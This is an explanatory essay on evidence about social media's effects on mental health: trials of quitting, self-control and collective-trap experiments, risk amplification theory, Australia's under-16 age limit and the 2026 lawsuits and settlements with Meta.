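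The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this mismatch in the 1980s. Writing mainly about heart disease, he observed that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, and called this the prevention paradox. Many people at slightly raised risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. But because each person's risk is only slightly raised, hardly any of them will feel they have much to gain from prevention. Applied to phones, the paradox means that the users who would benefit from oversight have almost no personal experience that would lead them to ask for it.

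A shift like the one in the example seems to have happened as Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health. It compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between colleges and of national trends that affect all students alike.

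After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The researchers calculate that this raised the number of students with depression from 25 to 27 in every hundred, though shifting a bell curve by 0.085 SD would give nearly 28. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at risk of mental illness, and diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose in that group. The effect grew with the length of exposure, up to about two and a half years.

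Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. Students who lived off campus, and so missed more of campus social life, suffered more. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs. This fits what people posted at the time.

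The website in the study has since changed a great deal. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that it had no content feed and no general photo sharing at the time. The study also relies on students' reports of their own symptoms. But it compares whole campuses over several terms, which trials with individual volunteers cannot do.

Some advocates treat effects of this size as grounds for action. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes one such argument from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving well-being. The institute grants that many scholars would call an effect of 0.09 SD trivial, but argues that it could add up to substantial harm across millions or billions of young users.

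The multiplication is correct, but it can mislead in two ways. Most of the 650,000 people in the example were already close to the threshold, and the product made each of them only 0.06 SD worse. Counting them as new cases makes a small harm spread across many people look like a large harm to 650,000. The calculation also multiplies any error in the estimate. If half of the 0.06 SD came from participants reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, the true count would be about 325,000.

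### The case that the harm is overstated

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported on three large surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and that eating potatoes regularly had nearly as negative an association with well-being. They ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways because earlier researchers using the same data could get almost any answer by choosing which questions to combine.

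A 0.4% share of the variation in well-being corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06, so an adolescent whose use is one SD above average would score about 0.06 SD below average on well-being. This is close to the Facebook effect on adults, although that figure comes from an experiment and this one is a correlation. The two camps often agree on such numbers but disagree about whether they matter.

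Researchers also disagree about what causes what. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescent mental health, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found none, small ones or a mixture. She wrote that studies following young people over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large review in which heavy use of digital media, especially social media, generally went with more depression and behavioural problems among children and teenagers. Following people over time is better than surveying them once, but Allcott and colleagues had found that comparing the same people at different times could show an effect in the wrong direction, so the review does not answer Odgers's argument.

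In *The Kids Are All Right Online*, Ferguson (2026) criticizes graphs showing teenage distress rising along with smartphone use. He argues that they often cover a conveniently short run of years, and that trends in mental health rise and fall without any clear cause. International comparisons give him some support. According to the executive summary of the World Happiness Report (2026), young people's happiness has not fallen relative to that of adults in much of the world, although social media are just as common there. The report also found that, for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from heavy to light social media use. These are correlations too, and happy girls may find it easier to feel that they belong.

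Orben notes that researchers in the 1940s worried that children were addicted to radio crime dramas, and that comics, television and video games later caused similar alarm. In her account, politicians and parents demand answers about each new medium, and researchers start again almost from nothing. Before they have produced good evidence, a newer technology takes over the public's attention. The earlier false alarms show that widespread worry is weak evidence of harm, although the current alarm could still be correct.

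If the sceptics are right, the public may overrate the danger of phones. Surveys cited by Castelo and colleagues found that half of American smartphone users, and 80% of those under 30, worry that they use their phones too much. A user who cannot detect a small harm cannot rule one out either, and so has little personal evidence to correct an exaggerated fear. Quitting may even reinforce the fear, because people tend to take a break when they feel bad. Many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway, but they may credit the break.

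Users cannot learn much from their own experience about a small effect, whether harmful or beneficial, so their beliefs may depend largely on what they read and hear. Much of what they have read and heard about smartphones has been alarming, which is a serious challenge to the claim that convenient products escape notice.

### What the newest evidence settles

Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and his colleague Zach Rausch reply to the trials by asking whether social media are reasonably safe for children, as one would ask of any other product. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), they answer no and cite seven lines of evidence, including surveys of young people and their parents, company documents, experiments and natural experiments. Several independent kinds of evidence are stronger than one, but surveys of users and parents can do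 little to establish a small average effect if people are as bad at detecting one as the arithmetic suggests. The surveys are better evidence of severe or visible harms, such as harassment or sexual exploitation.

Felton's narrower point holds even if every trial is accurate. The trials measure what happens when one person, usually an adult who has used social media for years, quits for a few weeks while everyone else carries on. The worry about teenagers concerns a whole generation that took up social media at an impressionable age and kept using it for years. Mass adoption could harm even those who never join, for instance by leaving them out of friends' plans or by spreading distress from friend to friend. A small effect in the trials is therefore weak evidence against a large effect of mass adoption, though it is not evidence for one either. Felton does not fully endorse the idea that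 social media caused the decline in teenage mental health.

The college study comes closest to testing his point, because Facebook reached whole student bodies. Its estimate of 0.085 SD is about 40% larger than the estimate for adults who left Facebook in 2020. If mass adoption had multiplied the harm many times over, we might expect a bigger gap. But the students were young adults, and the website was far less absorbing than its successors.

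Reviews that pool the trials disagree. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) combined 35 experiments with 7,160 participants and found that cutting back improved depressive symptoms by 0.22 SD and anxiety by 0.19 SD. From this, it estimates that a short-term reduction in use worldwide could prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled trials in which people gave up social media altogether. According to PsyPost's *taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, it found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and longer breaks, of up to nearly a month, did no better than short ones.

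Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different outcomes, since depressive symptoms are not the same as everyday feelings. Trial size probably matters too. The 35 experiments averaged about 200 people each, and a trial that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. Estimates from small trials vary widely, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones. Allcott and colleagues found the same pattern among seven earlier experiments. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD, and both extremes came from trials with about 150 people. It is hard to put much trust in the 17.5% figure because it extrapolates to the whole world from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and mainly involved people of college age.

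For adults, the evidence suggests a small average gain from a few weeks without Facebook, between about 0.03 and 0.09 SD in the largest trial. Instagram's effect is less certain. Cutting off mobile internet may do more, at least for people who already want to use their phones less. These findings may not hold for teenagers. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) gathered 32 randomised trials, all of college students or adults, with an average age of 23. No trial has measured the effects of years of use on someone who starts at 12.

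In December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep out children under 16. By removing whole groups of friends at once, the ban could have shown whether children are happier without the platforms. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still on the restricted platforms three months later, some with fake or borrowed accounts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator found much the same, and also found that parents had become less aware of what their children were doing online. Ferguson takes the ban as proof of failed policy, and so far it has failed to keep children off the platforms. We can't use it to judge whether they would be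 happier off them until many more leave.

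## Why people who see a harm keep using the product

People who think they have a problem with a product often do little about it. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song surveyed American smartphone owners and found that more than half thought they used their phones too much. Only 5% used an app to limit their screen time.

Some people who see a harm may plan to cut down and fail. Others may stay on an app they dislike because their friends are on it, or may no longer believe that anything they do will make a difference. Many economists would add that the product may be worth its drawbacks to them. Which explanation is right affects what, if anything, users would ask of a regulator.

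### Planning to stop and not stopping

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. A common way to model it is to multiply everything in the future by a number β that is less than 1:

value = what happens now + β × what happens later

Suppose half an hour of videos at midnight gives a phone owner 10 points of pleasure and 12 points of tiredness the next day, and that the owner multiplies the value of anything in the future by β = 0.7. At midnight the videos are worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so the owner watches them. The previous morning, both the pleasure and the tiredness were in the future, so the same half hour was worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4. The owner therefore plans each morning to go to sleep on time and breaks the plan each night, even though they correctly predict how tired they will be.

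Habit adds to the problem because using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe habit as a stock that use builds up and time wears down:

next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

ρ is the share of a habit that carries over from one three-week period to the next. People are glad of some habits. But if present bias makes someone use an app more than they planned, habit makes the next plan harder to keep.

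To measure both forces, the researchers recruited about 2,000 adults with Android phones in the spring of 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. They offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps during one three-week period. Separately, they gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it on the spot.

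The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After they stopped, the people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that part of the use had been habit.

Participants earned nothing for setting limits, so those who were happy with their plans and kept to them had no reason to set any. Yet 89% of those who had the tool set limits tight enough to affect them, and their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People would probably not pay to restrict their own choices unless they expected to choose badly.

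In the main estimate, self-control problems cause 31% of the use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the 24 minutes a day that the limits removed in the first three weeks, because the researchers added the long-run effect of habit. In their model, each minute of steady daily use builds enough habit to add another 0.49 minutes, which builds more habit in turn. Twenty-four minutes of temptation therefore grow to 24 / (1 − 0.49), or roughly 48.

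The first 24 minutes were measured, but the other 24 are estimated from a model that doesn't fit one of the results. If habits weaken as people use an app less, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. People also spent about half of the time they saved on other apps on the same phone. But the estimate rises when the researchers reweight their volunteers to resemble the American population.

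Individuals also differ a lot from the average. In a later policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They note that short videos have spread widely since 2020, so the figures may be out of date.

Ignorance explains little of this. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%, and they accurately predicted how long the effect of the payments would last. But when they learned three weeks in advance that payments were coming, they hardly cut back to prepare, although weakening the habit early would have made the money easier to earn. They cut back only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who act on what they know about habits. Telling such people that apps are habit-forming would probably not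 change much.

### Staying because everyone else stays

A student with perfect self-control might still keep an app she dislikes, because leaving would cut her off from friends who use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist.

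The researchers tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students, using TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, maps apps. Students first made a series of choices between keeping an app and leaving it for four weeks in return for various sums. The researchers would then pick one student per university at random, and a computer would set an offer. If the student had been willing to leave for less, they would be paid the computer's offer to leave. Otherwise, they would keep the app and receive nothing. Students therefore gained nothing by exaggerating what the app was worth to them.

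Students next said how much they would need to be paid to leave if the researchers also asked every other participant at their university to leave. Then they chose between all participants leaving, themselves included, and all participants staying. The researchers added money to one option or the other to find the sum at which each student switched. The table gives the results from the later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

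| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users' average price for leaving while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Users' average price for leaving when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What the average user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |
| Users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |

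The usual measure of what a free product is worth, consumer surplus, uses only the first row. It compares using the app with not using it while everyone else carries on. To see what this misses, set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse than that, or −$79. Consumer surplus is the difference between −$79 and −$24, which makes TikTok look like a benefit of $55 to someone who would be better off without it. (The sum is rough, since people tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it.)

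A product is a trap only if it makes life worse for people who don't use it. People without an ordinary product such as a dishwasher lose nothing when their neighbours buy one, but most of the students who did not use TikTok would have paid to have it gone from campus.

The researchers asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. A third of the TikTok users and 11% of the Instagram users mentioned addiction, so the same person may both be caught in a trap and have trouble with self-control.

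Maps apps were a check on whether students would wish away any digital product if asked. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that students put a positive value on maps even when the choice was for the whole campus. This value was lower than the one they put on their own access, but the drop was significantly smaller than for Instagram. Few students mentioned fear of missing out when asked about maps, so some of the drop for social media may also come from something else, such as dislike of large technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones.

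### How far to trust the students' answers

For most students, the choice to pay to abolish Instagram on campus was nearly hypothetical. The researchers promised to carry out a campus-wide break only if they could recruit more than two thirds of the students at a university. Students put the chance of that at a surprisingly high 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were keener for everyone to leave. But only one student at each university would decide for the others, so any one student's answer was very unlikely to cost them anything. "Paying" also meant turning down money from the researchers, which may be less painful than spending one's own.

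The students also knew that the researchers would compensate classmates who had to leave. This may have made a campus-wide break seem kinder than a real ban would be. But the choices about maps had the same structure, and students did not want everyone to give up maps.

A more serious problem is that many students refused to take part. To join, they had to give the researchers their account names, and only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing. Among the Instagram users who refused, 42% said that they did not want to be without their account while their friends still had theirs. In the draft, 39% of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many students feel trapped, although 39% is still a lot for a product that people use by choice.

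The samples were also small. The draft's main analysis covers 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users, but only 25 people who did not use Instagram, so the 56% in the table is about 14 students. The average loss of $6 for Instagram is much less reliable than the $24 for TikTok.

The answers are also not always consistent. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the platform for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some wanted a temporary break, say before exams. Instagram users showed the opposite pattern, with 46% willing to pay and 57% preferring a world without it.

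All the participants were college students, who see the same people every day and may have more to lose by missing a message than a 50-year-old does. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Despite these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that the price people demand to stop using an app can be a poor guide to whether they are glad it exists.

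### Giving up

Many people object to companies collecting data about them but keep handing it over. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow use the term digital resignation for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response and argue that routine business practices encourage it.

It might be rational to keep using a product despite seeing its harm. Suppose protecting one's data takes $20 worth of effort a year, in changing settings, reading policies and avoiding certain apps. Someone who values privacy at $200 a year should make the effort if it has a 50% chance of working, because it is then worth $100. If the chance is only 5%, the effort is worth only $10, so it makes sense not to bother. A neighbour who values privacy at $10 in total would not bother either. An observer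 would see the same behaviour from both, even though the first person has a serious complaint and the neighbour does not.

What people say about privacy often doesn't match how they behave, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. In one experiment, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered some MIT students free pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students more willing to share the addresses, including students who said they cared about privacy. A natural conclusion is that people care less about privacy than they claim.

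The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox. When people give one piece of information to one company, they are judging a particular risk, and their choice does not show how much they value privacy in general or whether they want the law to protect it. Solove also points out that managing privacy company by company never ends, so people who neglect it may only be short of time. Resignation may also explain why people give data away, if they assume that companies will get it anyway.

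The evidence for resignation differs from that for the other explanations because Draper and Turow propose a theoretical framework and do not estimate how many users it describes. People may also say they are powerless because it sounds better than saying they can't be bothered. Researchers could test this by offering a control that plainly works and seeing who uses it. The screen-time experiment did something similar. Hardly anyone had a limiting app beforehand, but nearly nine in ten set limits once the researchers gave them a tool and guided them through it. Low use of existing tools is therefore weak evidence that people don't want them. Such a test would be harder to run for privacy, because users can see whether an app has closed but not whether a company has stopped collecting their data.

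### The economists' reply

One objection is that people who keep using a product, and turn down substantial sums to stop, must be getting something from it. Economists call this revealed preference, and Starr used it in 1969 to infer acceptable risk from people's behavior.

Users put a high value on access to social media. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, the median user needed about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. An earlier version by Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni concludes that digital goods have brought large gains in well-being that GDP misses, since free services add little to measured output. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2026) studied 19,923 American users of four platforms and found that the average value of a month's access ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. They estimate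 that each platform produces between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States.

This is a strong answer to the self-control explanation. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or between $6 and $7 a month for all six apps, which is small next to $101 for Facebook alone. The response to $2.50 an hour showed that people would have given up most of the minutes they regret for little money, while the first few minutes of the day may be worth a great deal to them. Allcott and colleagues accept that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it overall. However, their three-month experiment could not measure effects that build up over years, so their estimate leaves these out. The prices users name have the same gap, because they can reflect only the harms users know about.

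The reply is weaker against the trap argument. Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same question as Brynjolfsson and Aral and got a similar answer, with students wanting about $50 to leave on their own. The dispute is over how to interpret the $50, which larger surveys of the same kind cannot settle. Aral and colleagues also surveyed only active users, so their totals leave out non-users whom a platform's popularity makes worse off. Their results do suggest that people would miss more than their friends, because direct connections accounted for only 8% to 24% of a platform's value. Similarly, TikTok users in the campus experiment still wanted $39 to leave when the researchers were asking their fellow students to leave too, so much of what they valued did not depend on those students being there.

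Revealed preference is least informative about people who are resigned to a harm. If people believe that companies will collect their data whether or not they use a particular app, they will see no privacy benefit in quitting and will keep the app for even a trivial benefit. Their continued use shows that the app has some value to them, but not that the value exceeds the harm.

### Personal tools or common rules

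People who struggle with self-control want protection from their own later choices. A screen-time limit provides it, and participants in the experiment were willing to pay for one. Other people's use matters little to this problem, so if self-control were the only explanation, we would expect demand for better tools but little pressure for laws that bind everyone. There might be some pressure on behalf of children, since parents may not trust them to set their own limits.

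Such a tool doesn't help a student in a product market trap. If she blocks TikTok on her own phone, she is in the worst position, off the app while everyone else is on it. She needs the others to leave too. A friendly agreement may not be enough, because the average TikTok user wanted $39 to stay off even when others were being asked to leave, so each student would be tempted to go back. Of the three explanations, only this one predicts a demand for rules that apply to everybody. It also predicts opposition, since four in ten TikTok users in the experiment would not have paid anything to see it gone.

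Resigned users would presumably welcome rules too, because a law could do what they cannot do alone. But in an interview with the University of Sydney, Draper said that feeling powerless over privacy could discourage collective as well as individual action. Such people might tell a pollster that they favour regulation but never ask a politician for it.

An experiment with parents shows how far private choices and support for rules can diverge. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI assistant for their teenager. Parents would pay more when they believed more teenagers were using AI. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), the working paper, reports that after learning about possible harms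 of unstructured AI use, parents thought less of AI and became more likely to support banning it in schools. They were still willing to pay as much for it as before, so subscription data alone would not have shown that the warning had any effect.

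## How the harms of social media became a public issue

A private complaint about a product becomes a public issue only if other people pick it up and pass it on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how that happens. The paper mainly seeks to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause an outcry. Its framework also covers serious risks that draw little public reaction, but the paper discusses these at much less length.

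### How signals about a risk grow or fade

The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of a polluted site. It happens at a particular time and place, and people learn something about the risk from it. News of it then passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call stations: the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and friends and colleagues. People at each station ignore some signals about the risk, strengthen others (social amplification), weaken others (attenuation), and add their own interpretation. The public's reaction has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules or distrust of similar technologies, and these can start the process again.

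The paper has no equations, but a simple calculation shows how much the stations matter. If a signal passes through four stations and each halves it, about 6% reaches the public, whereas if each increases it by half, the public receives about five times the original. In both cases, there must first be an event to produce the signal.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the paper's main case of amplification. Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity it released. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world.

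Kasperson and colleagues' examples of attenuation include smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to radon, but it has never caused nearly as much alarm as Three Mile Island did. Radon has no smell, no company put it there, and a death from it looks like any other death from lung cancer. Kasperson and colleagues note that people need some attenuation because nobody could cope with attending to every risk at once.

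How strongly the public reacts to an event depends partly on what people think it foretells. A train wreck may kill many people and change little, because people understand trains. A small accident at a reactor can alarm a whole country if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control. The paper lists several events with this kind of signal value, including the resignation of officials or managers on grounds of conscience, which suggests that those in charge are hiding the risk.

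### Hazards that produce no events

Roger and Jeanne Kasperson returned to attenuation in a 1991 essay, "Hidden Hazards", which asks why some hazards go unnoticed or unattended until they have done great damage. They described five kinds:

- Global elusive hazards, such as acid rain, have slow and scattered effects with tangled causes.
- Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values play down the harm or prize the benefit.
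- Marginal hazards fall on people whom the rest of society seldom sees.
- Amplification-driven hazards do much of their damage through public reactions, which ordinary risk assessments leave out.
- Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond.

Social media in the 2010s would fit at least three of these categories. Any effect on mood was slow and scattered, many people admired the companies and thought adults should spend their time as they pleased, and habits changed faster than schools or legislatures did. The categories are loose, since one product fits so many of them. Still, the list explains how a hazard can stay hidden without anyone concealing it, which the 1988 framework mostly leaves out.

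### From Facebook's launch to age limits

Facebook launched in 2004 under American laws that predated it. Section 230 of a 1996 law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A 1998 law on children's privacy led most platforms to set a minimum age of 13, which they did little to enforce. For more than a decade, social media use grew enormously with little new regulation. When politicians criticized the platforms, they were usually responding to specific events, such as Russian interference in the 2016 election or the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal of 2018.

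In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving Facebook. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls' own reports and covered only those who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook pointed this out and added that, on most other problems, more teenagers thought Instagram helped than hurt.

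The slide was weaker evidence of cause and effect than any of the trials in which researchers paid people to log off, but it was a very strong signal because it came from the company's own researchers and the company had kept it private. Within weeks, Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram and Haugen testified before the Senate. In November, a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation.

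After that, the issue was mostly about children and teenagers. In 2023 the US Surgeon General issued a warning about social media and young people's mental health, and dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* followed in March 2024. Meanwhile, schools were banning phones. France had done so nationally in 2018, and by the end of 2024 UNESCO counted bans in 79 education systems, about 40% of the total. Schools were an easy place to begin because they already control pupils' day and teachers can see the distraction.

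Haidt's book had an unusually direct effect in Australia. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, says his wife finished it and told him he had to do something. His state drafted an age limit for social media, the federal government took up the idea, and in November 2024 Parliament passed a national minimum age of 16, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have since taken steps toward similar laws, according to Xinhua. The House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a ban for under-16s, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

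### Nearly a year of Australia's age limit

The main published measurements come from the rule's first few months. Australia's internet regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule took effect and again in March and April 2026, when 803 children answered, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the main results:

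| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of Australian teens with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant drops in account ownership on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. The law restricts accounts, so children can still watch videos without logging in, and those who do are counted as users. They may lose the messages and personal recommendations that worry parents most, but also the safety settings that come with a teenager's account.

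The University of Newcastle study, which followed 408 adolescents, helps explain the weak result. About two thirds had encountered an age check, but it usually only asked them to state their age or supply a photo. Daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the rule does not cover. Use may have risen among the younger teenagers too without the rule, which would mean it had slightly more effect than the before-and-after figures suggest, but the sample is too small to be sure.

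*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there is no clear evidence that they turned to AI instead of social media.

Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teen accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the survey's fall of ten percentage points is about 200,000 children. The two figures can differ this much because they cover different periods, one child can have several accounts, and a child who loses an account can open another. The number of accounts removed is therefore a poor measure of how many children have left.

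iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has compared the rule to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable in that drinking ages have never stopped all teenagers from drinking. But a shop that takes customers' word for their age is not enforcing the drinking age, and the same applies to a platform that takes users' word for theirs. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. None of the figures so far measures sleep, mood or schoolwork.

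### One verdict and many settlements

ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) explains that American lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over design, such as videos that play automatically, instead of over what users had posted. The first case to reach a jury was that of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies have appealed.

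The verdict does not conflict with the small average effects found in trials, because the jury had to decide only about one user.

No other young person's case has produced a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two plaintiffs chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October, with two teenage plaintiffs who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. Meta settled with the second of them two days after jury selection began, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. Thousands of lawsuits are still pending.

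The largest sums have come from cases brought by states:

| 2026 | Case against Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico, over child predators | Verdict of $375 million |
| August | New Mexico, over young people's mental health | $567 million and changes to the apps; Meta said it would appeal |
| August | 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories, over addictive design and deception | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion; no admission of wrongdoing; needs court approval |
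| October | New Mexico, over privacy and hate speech | Penalty of $25 billion; Meta said it would appeal |

The March figure comes from This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. Most of the $567 million is for treating young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The terms of the multistate settlement come from the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

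Meta would spread the payments over ten years, so the yearly cost would be at most about 1% of its 2024 revenue. The changes to the apps may matter more. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent could lift. They would no longer see like counts, and they could choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm.

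### What changed perception

New research does not explain well why the harms became a public issue when they did. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges appeared in 2022, after the leak, and the largest trial of logging off appeared in 2025, after Australia had passed its law. Both found small average effects. Haidt's book did reach a wide public, but other researchers disputed it from the start. Their objections may not have calmed anyone, since Kasperson and colleagues expected disputes among experts to make people more worried about a risk they already fear.

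Individual victims gave newspapers a specific event to report, which a diffuse harm does not. In Britain, the turning point was the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father spoke publicly about it in 2019, and within weeks Instagram promised to ban graphic images of self-harm. Such cases draw attention to the worst harms but do little to address smaller ones, such as a user losing an hour of sleep a week.

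Parents were receptive to warnings about social media. They worry about a child's phone because they have little control over what happens on it and don't get the enjoyment that makes it seem safer to the child. In autumn 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed American parents and teenagers. Among those at least somewhat concerned about teenagers' mental health, 44% of parents and 22% of teenagers named social media as what harmed it most. But parents had worried about screens for years before 2021, so their worry alone cannot explain why governments began to act when they did.

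The leaked documents explain that better, because they gave officials a company to blame and grounds for alleging deception. The attorneys general opened their investigation two months later. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, argues that distrust of institutions and their managers plays an important part in amplifying risk. Distrust seems to have played that part in court as well. Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal documents about the platforms' addictive nature, and jurors did not find Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

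The leak did not produce a lasting rise in public demand for regulation. Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does. In 2018, 51% said yes. The figure was 56% in April 2021, five months before the leak, but 44% in the spring of 2022 and 51% in early 2024. The question covers all large technology companies, not just social media, and the 2021 peak may partly reflect anger over the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts that January.

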